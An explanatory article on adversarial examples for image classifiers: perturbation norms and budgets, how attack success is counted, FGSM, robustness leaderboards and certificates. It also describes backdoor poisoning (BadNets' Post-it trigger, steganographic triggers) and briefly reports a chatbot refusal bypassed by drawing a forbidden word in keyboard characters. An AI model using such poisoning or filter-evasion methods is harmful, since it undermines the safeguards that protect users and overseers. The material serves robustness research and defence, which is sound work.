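# Why the success rate of adversarial examples depends on how tight the similarity constraint is

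## What a similarity constraint is and how attack success is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although it still closely resembles the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which found that changes too faint to see could make image classifiers mislabel pictures they had previously labelled correctly. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech, text, malware and network traffic. In every case, the attacker has to make the model err while keeping the altered input similar to the original. The more strictly "similar" is defined, the fewer inputs an attacker can generally turn into successful attacks.

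The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph and gave both versions to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

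The perturbation is the altered input minus the original. The similarity constraint limits how large the perturbation can be, and the largest size allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε.

### Measuring the size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual form of the constraint, which accepts an altered input x′ only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a chosen distance between inputs. This assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

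For images the distance is nearly always a norm, a single number that sums up a list of changes. Take a grey image of three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, and suppose an attacker turns it into 104, 150 and 197. The perturbation is (4, 0, −3), and four norms are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes without their signs: 4 + 0 + 3 = 7.
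- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the ℓp norm as ‖v‖p = (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, and the formula approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. Most papers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so an ℓ∞ size of 4 becomes 4/255.

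The choice of norm matters as much as the budget. Compare the perturbation above with one that puts all its change into a single pixel:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, −3) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (7, 0, 0) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Any ℓ1 budget allows both changes or neither. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows only the spread-out change, and an ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only the concentrated one, so neither constraint is tighter than the other. A constraint clearly becomes tighter when the norm stays the same and the budget shrinks.

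No norm matches human eyesight perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Even within one norm, the attacker faces a trade-off. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit, explains that with the method behind the panda picture, a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

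Text and code need other constraints because a word can't be changed by adding a small number to it, so the perturbation is a list of edits. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires altered text to preserve the original meaning and altered programs or network traffic to respect the constraints of their application. For text, one measurable constraint is a cap on the number of edits, such as three replaced words, which works much like an ℓ0 budget. Another is embedding similarity. A separate language model converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The constraint sets a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, and raising that minimum tightens the constraint.

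The size of an edit doesn't always match the change in meaning. Inserting "not" is one edit, but it reverses a sentence. NIST describes the opposite case, in which attackers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. This changed the text a great deal but kept its meaning, and a chatbot that refused the plain word answered the drawn one. For code, the usual requirement is that the program still does the same job, as it does after someone renames a variable. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware the size of the change may not matter, so long as the program stays malicious and the detector misses it.

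### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack reaches its goal within the constraint. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares about a hundred attack implementations, define it through distances. If d is the size of the successful perturbation that the attack found for an input, then

success rate at ε = (number of inputs with d ≤ ε) ÷ (number of inputs attacked).

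The attack success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. Some studies attack every input, including those the model already gets wrong, which count as successes at distance zero. Others attack only inputs the model classifies correctly. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 images and an attack fools it on half of those 80. The success rate is 50% measured over those 80 images and 60% measured over all 100. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right under attack, is 40% either way.

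Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so at a given budget the best possible targeted rate cannot exceed the best possible untargeted rate. Targeted rates also depend on the target, and Carlini and Wagner report results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice, trying each wrong class in turn can succeed more often than a single untargeted run. This can happen because an untargeted search may miss adversarial examples that exist.

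### The success curve as a count of distances

For each input there is some smallest perturbation that makes the model err. Its size is the minimum adversarial distance. An ideal attacker, who always finds that perturbation, succeeds at budget ε exactly when the distance is no larger than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state this for robust accuracy, as the share of inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε. Turned round, it reads:

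ideal success rate at ε = share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distance is at most ε.

Statisticians call this the cumulative distribution of the distances. For example, ten hypothetical images might have minimum ℓ∞ distances of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14 and 30, in units of 1/255.

| Budget | Distances within it | Ideal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1, 2, 2 | 30% |
| 4/255 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
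| 8/255 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 70% |

The success curve plots the success rate against the budget. It is steep where many distances lie close together and flat where there are none. For example, cutting the budget from 29/255 to 14/255 would not change the success rate on these ten images. How much a tighter constraint helps the defender therefore depends on where the distances fall, which differs from model to model.

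As the budget grows, attack success must eventually reach its maximum. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into the same flat grey, as Carlini and colleagues observe, so no classifier can do better than guess. A constraint this loose no longer keeps the altered picture similar to the original.

### Why loosening the rule cannot hurt the best attacker

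The same conclusion follows without using distances, which is useful for text and code, where a constraint may combine several conditions. A looser version of a constraint allows every perturbation that the tight version allows, so any perturbation that succeeded under the tight version is still available. Loosening the constraint therefore either raises the best possible success rate or leaves it unchanged.

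Real attacks can break this rule because they search for a limited time and may miss adversarial examples that the constraint allows. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports attacks on 800 correctly classified photographs under an ℓ1 budget, first without and then with a cap on the change to any single pixel value. The attack took 100 steps from one starting point. It succeeded on 63.50% of the images without the cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though the cap makes the constraint strictly tighter. Every change that succeeded under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed an allowed solution on at least 122 images.

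Shirian and colleagues attribute this anomaly to the optimiser. A gradient attack follows the local slope of the model's error, and a different constraint sends it along a different path. If so, more searching should shrink the anomaly, and it did when they tested another classifier on 700 images. The capped attack (this time at 64/255) led by 4 percentage points with one run per image and by 2 with the best of five runs.

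Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. Counting every success under a tight constraint as a success under looser ones removes the drop, but the attack may still miss adversarial examples. As Scionis and colleagues stress, the distance an attack finds is never smaller than the true minimum. A measured success curve therefore lies on or below the ideal one, and a low measured rate may come from a robust model or from a weak attack.

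### Three ways to pose the attack

An attacker who wants a large error and a small perturbation has to decide how to trade one for the other.

Fixed-budget attacks set a limit on the perturbation's size in advance and maximise the model's error within it. Projected gradient descent, the standard example, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the error. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit, a projection moves it back to the nearest allowed one. Extra steps can enlarge the perturbation until it reaches the limit, and after that they can only find a more effective perturbation within the limit.

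Minimum-norm attacks instead require an error and minimise the size of the perturbation. Once such an attack succeeds, it uses any extra steps to shrink the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues explain that gradient descent cannot handle the error requirement directly, because the label changes abruptly, which leaves no gradient to follow.

The weighted-sum form avoids that difficulty by minimising c × size + loss, where the loss is low when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues used this form and searched over the weight c. A large c keeps the perturbation small but risks failure, while a small c allows a larger perturbation that makes the model confidently wrong. Extra steps may enlarge or shrink the perturbation, depending on whether it starts smaller or larger than the size that balances the two terms for the chosen c.

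A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for every input, and sorting those distances gives the whole success curve from one run. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve per run. To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success, then narrow the range to find the smallest budget that works.

An attack's realised perturbation can be smaller than its budget allows. With a budget of 8/255, an attack may succeed with a perturbation of 5/255, and the success rate counts it the same as one that uses the full 8/255. Shirian and colleagues had to account for this when they compared the shapes of capped and uncapped perturbations, since a capped attack might look gentler only because it changed the image less overall. For each image, they reran the uncapped attack with the capped attack's realised size as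 its budget, so that both could make about the same total change.

### Backdoors, where the attacker also shapes the model

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses in a model that the attacker has not tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the weakness during training, and the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a classifier of US street signs by poisoning its training data, which means adding altered examples with labels they chose. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could then make the classifier label it a speed limit sign. Accuracy on signs without a trigger fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary pictures would have seen nothing wrong. For backdoor attacks, the success rate is the share of inputs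 containing the trigger for which the model gives the answer the attacker planned.

A similarity constraint can apply to the training data, to the inputs the model receives in use, or to both. If a defender may inspect the training data, the poisoned examples have to pass for ordinary ones. NIST's category of clean-label attacks covers part of this requirement, since the attacker cannot change the labels of the poisoned examples. If someone may look at the inputs once the model is in use, the triggered input has to resemble the original. An attacker who expects both checks has to satisfy both constraints at once. *BadNets* assumes a customer who has handed training over to the attacker and never sees the poisoned data, so only the check on inputs remains. A Post-it note passes that check because it looks harmless, although anyone can see it. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks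 via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) sets a stricter standard. Its attack hides a string of text in the pixel values, and it uses two measures of perceptual similarity to compare the triggered image with the original. A longer string makes the backdoor more effective.

The nested-set argument still holds for the best possible backdoor. But the attacker now chooses the poisoned data and the trigger together, and the trained model depends on that choice. A tighter limit on the poisoned data therefore restricts which backdoors the attacker can plant during training.

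## A linear classifier, where the success curve can be calculated

A linear classifier is simple enough that its ideal success curve follows from a short calculation. The classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A positive score means one class, say "cat", and a negative score means the other, "dog". The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary.

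### How far a perturbation can move the score

Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. This change does not depend on the original input, so the same perturbation moves every image's score by the same amount. The attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible within the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. The product wᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible increase in the score is the sum of these maxima, ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁. The perturbation that produces it is ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses all the signs.

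Other norms lead to other perturbations. For the weights w = (2, −3, 6), the results are:

| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation of size ε | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (ε, −ε, ε) | 11ε |
| ℓ2 | (2ε/7, −3ε/7, 6ε/7) | 7ε |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, ε) | 6ε |

An ℓ2 attacker moves in the direction of w, while an ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. The numbers 11, 7 and 6 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses Hölder's inequality to derive the general rule that a perturbation of ℓp size ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm.

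To cause an error, the perturbation has to bring the score to zero. It can do so only if ε‖w‖q is at least as large as |w·x + b|, the input's margin. The smallest budget that works is therefore

minimum adversarial distance = |w·x + b| ÷ ‖w‖q.

With the weights above, an input that scores 22 has an ℓ∞ distance of 22/11 = 2. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten would raise the score to 220 but leave the distance at 2, because the dual norm would also grow tenfold. A high score alone therefore doesn't make an input hard to attack.

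### The fast gradient sign method

The gradient of a function lists how fast its value changes as each input rises. For a linear score, the gradient is w everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack on any model whose gradient an attacker can compute, and used it to make the panda picture. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the gradient of the training loss J, which is high when the model is wrong, and sets

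δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. The loss falls as the score moves further toward the correct side, so its gradient points along w or directly against it, and the gradient's signs match those derived above. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That budget is large, but they argue that it suits these images because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. People can still read the altered digits.

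### A worked success curve

Suppose a classifier takes colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier has 3,072 inputs. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. A negative margin means that the classifier already gets the image wrong. The example ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

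The dual norm is ‖w‖₁ = 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, so an ℓ∞ attack can reduce every margin by 30.72ε. At ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the reduction is 0.48. The classifier then gets every image with a margin below 0.48 wrong. That threshold lies (0.48 − 1)/0.4 = −1.3 standard deviations from the mean, and 9.8% of a normal distribution lies below it. The other budgets work the same way:

| Budget ε | Reduction in margin | Threshold, in standard deviations from the mean | Error rate |
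|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.50 | 0.6% |
| 2/255 | 0.24 | −1.90 | 2.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.48 | −1.30 | 9.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.96 | −0.09 | 46% |
| 16/255 | 1.93 | +2.32 | 99% |

These rates count all images, including the 0.6% that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

The error rate forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the budget because the minimum adversarial distances, like the margins, follow a bell curve. Dividing the margins by 30.72 gives these distances, which have a mean of 8.3/255 and a standard deviation of 3.3/255. Few images lie very close to the boundary, so the first 1/255 of budget adds less than one percentage point to the error rate. The same increase adds about 12 points around 8/255, where the distances are most concentrated. By 16/255, hardly any images are still classified correctly. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 therefore prevents almost four in five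 errors, while halving it from 32/255 to 16/255 prevents about one in a hundred.

Whether the success curve starts slowly depends on the margins. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) analyse inputs that follow a bell curve centred on zero, so scores are concentrated near the decision boundary. Attack success then rises fastest at the smallest budgets, with no slow start.

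### Why random noise does so little

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value by ε, instead of following the signs of the weights. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The total change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, with the ℓ2 norm in place of the ℓ1 norm.

In the worked example, ‖w‖₂ = 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55. At 8/255, the noise typically moves the score by 0.017, while the attack moves it by 0.96, 55 times as far. The error rate under noise stays at 0.6%, even at 16/255. The noise would have to change each pixel value by 1.8, nearly twice the difference between black and white, before it typically moved the score by 1.

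Training a model on noisy images also protects it much less than training it on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with maxout networks, a type of neural network. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9%, while training on images with random changes of ±ε cut it only to 86.2%.

### More inputs give the attacker more to add up

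An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each input by up to ε, so every extra input lets the attacker move the score a little further. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the score changes by εmn for n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m. If m stays the same, doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in score.

In practice, m tends to shrink as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) notes that engineers usually start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, to keep the scores on a similar scale. A typical weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the attacker's total effect grows like √n. The paper proves that this growth holds for many standard networks before training. In its experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened with heavier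 penalties on large gradients.

In the worked example, going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels quadruples the number of inputs. If the weights halve and the margins stay the same, ‖w‖₁ doubles to 61.44. The error rate at a budget of 4/255 is then 46%, up from 10% at 32 × 32.

Experiments on real photographs and AI-generated pictures show the same trend. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to several resolutions and trained separate networks at each resolution. They then compared the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate against the hardest network to attack at each resolution. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures.

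The √n rule predicts a factor of 39 for this squared measure, so the real networks' vulnerability to attack grew more slowly than the simple model implies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the data or the design of the networks.

### Allowing changes to only some inputs

Limiting which inputs the attacker can change also tightens the constraint. For example, an attacker might control only one of several sensors or only part of an image. The derivation above still applies, but the dual norm now includes only the weights of those inputs.

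If the attacker can change k inputs chosen at random out of n, the sizes of their weights add up on average to k/n of the full ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, access to half the inputs is therefore worth about as much as half the budget. For ℓ2, the squares of the weights add up to k/n of their full total, and taking the square root gives a factor of √(k/n). Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, combine these cases into one rule, in which success depends only on

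effective budget = ε × (k/n)^(1/q).

In the worked example, an attacker with access to only a random tenth of the inputs has an effective budget of 0.8/255 instead of 8/255, and the error rate drops from 46% to about 1%.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on deep networks for three image collections. In the largest test, they attacked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on 10,000 photographs with 150,528 input values each. For each photograph, they randomly chose a new set of values that the attack could change, then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent. They counted every misclassified photograph as a success, including those the network had misclassified before the attack.

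The success curve differed for each share of changeable inputs. Rescaling the budgets by the rule made the curves nearly coincide, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Although derived for a linear classifier, the rule therefore also described nonlinear networks.

Success fell substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the inputs. Nothing in the rule singles out 10%, and the shape of the success curve probably explains the threshold. A generous budget puts the attacker on the flat top of the S, where losing most of the effective budget costs little. Further losses then bring the attacker down the steep part. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 160/255 would still cause 99% errors with a tenth of the inputs, but only about 2% with a hundredth. (A budget this large would make the changes obvious.)

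The rule works less well for ℓ1, where the best linear attack changes only the selected input with the largest weight. Success therefore depends on whether the random selection includes an input with a large weight. On the larger networks, measured ℓ1 success fell at the highest budgets, which Godfrey and colleagues thought might indicate a problem with their optimiser. They tested only random selections, and an attacker who could choose which inputs to change would do better by picking those with large weights.

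Earlier work had found the same scaling for the smallest successful perturbation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that restricting an ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier to k random directions in an n-dimensional input space makes this perturbation about √(n/k) times as large. When k is 1% of n, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as large. In tests on four deep networks, the measured increase was on average 4% to 10% above this prediction.

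A constraint can also forbid changes that alter the true answer. Vilucchio and colleagues model this with a second linear classifier that gives the correct labels, and they allow only perturbations that leave its score unchanged. For a linear model, this again has the same effect as a smaller budget. Under ℓ2, the budget is multiplied by the sine of the angle between the model's weights and the true ones. An angle of 30 degrees halves the budget, and if the model's weights point in exactly the true direction, no permitted perturbation can change its output.

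### Where the linear account stops holding

In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear within small regions of the input space, but the weights of that linear function change from region to region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that the path crossed many of these regions, typically more than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that a network is linear around each input.

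The crossings mean that the network is not exactly linear, but the gradient may change only a little at each border. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear estimate of the rise in loss, ε times the dual norm of the gradient, matched their experiments well at small budgets. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the decision boundaries of three networks and found that the boundaries were nearly flat, except where those of different classes met. The scaling rules can therefore work for a network that is close to linear, even if it curves enough for FGSM to miss the best perturbation.

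FGSM can lower the loss when it is meant to raise it. Suppose that raising one pixel's value increases the loss at a rate of 0.01 for the first 3/255, and then reduces it at a rate of 0.02. FGSM uses only the starting slope, so with a budget of 8/255 it raises the pixel by the full amount. The loss rises by 3 × 0.01/255 and then falls by 5 × 0.02/255, ending 0.07/255 lower than it started. Stopping at 3/255 would have kept the gain. Stronger attacks therefore take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

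## Image classifiers measured from very small to very large changes

A deep network has no simple formula like the linear classifier's, so researchers measure its success curve by attacking it at a range of budgets. Most of the measurements below use labelled images from either CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and deer, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless another norm is given.

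### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent, a minimum-norm attack, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies the unaltered image correctly and all four attacks fail.

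The ordinary network on the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10, correctly classifies 94.78% of images when they are unaltered and 0.0% under attack. The top entry in April 2026, a larger WideResNet-94-16, correctly classifies 93.68% when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack. Its developers used adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images. Of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, attacks succeed on 100% for the ordinary network and 21% for the top entry.

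An influential adversarially trained network from 2018 keeps 44.04% accuracy under the same test, so defences have improved a great deal since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category of the leaderboard, none published after 2024.

For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, and the 30 defended models in Bunzel's count average 46.69% robust accuracy. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 60% for a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, after adversarial training. Attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks almost always succeed. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang) reports success rates of almost 100% against an ordinary ResNet50, even though the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label. One of those attacks had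 a budget of only about 5/255.

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, measured the part of the curve where the constraint is looser. They ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent against CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255. "Free" adversarial training is a variant that avoids the extra computation of generating adversarial examples.

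| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | "Free" adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.78% | 87.25% | 86.05% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.86% | 47.04% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 28.68% | 27.52% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 19.69% | 15.63% |
| 20/255 | 0.0% | 14.46% | 8.39% |

These figures are robust accuracies over all test images. The first two for the ordinary network come from RobustBench. The other three follow from them, because the best attacker succeeds at least as often with a larger budget.

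The two defences seem to weaken steadily as the budget grows, with no abrupt change at the 8/255 used in training. Hameed and György write that the defences break down as soon as the budget exceeds 8/255, but in their own results the first defended network loses an average of 5.2 percentage points per 1/255 between 0 and 8/255, and 4.3 points per 1/255 between 8/255 and 12/255. The "free" network loses 4.9 points per 1/255 in both ranges.

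At the tight end, the order of the networks reverses. The ordinary network starts 7.5 points more accurate than the first defended one but is far less accurate by 8/255, so their curves must cross in between. Against an attacker with a small enough budget, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. Adversarial training typically reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

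### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Any attack may miss some adversarial examples, so its measured success rate is a lower bound on the true rate. The 73.71% measured robust accuracy at the top of the leaderboard is therefore an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy.

Stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of several leaderboard entries. One network scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when evaluators restarted the random search 30 times. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a transfer attack, in which attackers optimise perturbations on a different network, here the one the defence was built on, and then apply them to the target. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but RobustBench ranks it second because a tailored attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel's comparison uses only AutoAttack scores, so it puts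 MeanSparse first.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer on a particular image. For a linear classifier, it is enough to show that the margin exceeds ε times the dual norm of the weights, as in the previous section. For a deep network, a common method starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit's output can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified.

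This method can fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Suppose one unit outputs x and another outputs −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero. A method that tracks only the two ranges would conclude that the sum could be anything from −2 to 2. Such overestimates accumulate over the layers, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the remaining share is an upper bound on the attacker's true success:

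measured error under attack ≤ true error under the best attack ≤ 100% − certified share.

RobustBench lists both bounds for a small five-layer network published in 2020. The network is certified to classify 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 8/255, and it classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Under the best possible attack, it would therefore misclassify between 67.36% and 67.76% of the images. Few results in this field are so precise, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

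Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness to attacks where both are available, but they describe several limits of proofs. Developers usually have to design the network for a particular proof method. In 2019, proving anything about an arbitrary network of even modest size often required too much computation. A proof also covers only the images that someone has checked, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new images.

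### Taking the best of many attacks

Without a certificate, evaluators can still tighten the lower bound by trying more attacks. Scionis and colleagues did this for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, using 1,000 images per model and each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, of which three to six apply to each norm. Each attack ran for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, because a step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. They also ran versions that targeted each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the attack allowed it, versions with five random starting points.

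For every image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any of these runs found. Suppose attack A finds distances of 5/255 and 9/255 on two images, while attack B finds 7/255 and 6/255. At a budget of 6/255, each attack alone succeeds on one image. The combined distances are 5/255 and 6/255, so together the attacks succeed on both. Sorting the combined distances gives a success curve at least as high as that of any single attack.

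Running every attack takes many queries, so Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller combinations that come close to the full curve. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the curve most per query. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The score compares areas under the curves and reaches 100% when a combination matches the full pool at every budget.

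| Norm | Score at 4,000 queries | Score at 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% |

Tripling the queries helped most under ℓ1 and hardly at all under ℓ∞, the norm that attack designers have studied most. Some differences were larger than the averages. On one ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the new combination left 16.8% after 4,000 queries, 15.7% after 8,000 and 15.5% after 12,000. Under ℓ∞ at the usual budgets, AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points on average.

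Scionis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can reject a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower a network's measured robustness. The established defence's curve is also an estimate, though, and a better attack could lower it. All the attacks in the pool also rely on gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could look stronger than it is.

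### Rankings that depend on the budget

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places across these budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two. Some of these moves may reflect small differences in accuracy, because nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero at very large budgets and a handful of images can change the order.

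Other reversals are substantial. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks has 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks has 58.9%. The second network overtakes the first at larger budgets, so it is the better choice if larger changes are expected. The area under its whole accuracy curve is also slightly larger.

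The choice of norm matters at least as much as the size of the budget. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ still classified 66.7% of the images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks classified 51.7% correctly in the ℓ1 test and 35.7% in the ℓ∞ test, while one trained against ℓ0 attacks classified none correctly under ℓ∞.

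A success rate measured at one budget therefore does not reliably predict the rate at another, and comparing studies that used different budgets can mislead. Two earlier studies disagreed on whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, an older design, and Liu and colleagues trace the disagreement to the studies' different budgets. In their own comparison of 55 ImageNet models, they searched for the smallest successful budget on each image and plotted the whole curve.

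Scionis and colleagues offer a single-number summary score. It divides the area under a defence's robustness curve by the area for a hypothetical defence that does as well on every image as the best model tested. The score avoids an arbitrary choice of budget. But two defences can have the same area even if one is strong against small changes and the other against large ones, so someone choosing a defence who knows which changes to expect still needs the curve.

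### Carrying the curve to 100%

Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the success curve far beyond any budget a real attacker could use unnoticed, until the attack succeeds on every image. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every image has some successful perturbation. An attack that still fails on some images must be flawed, and its failures at small budgets are therefore also poor evidence that the classifier is robust.

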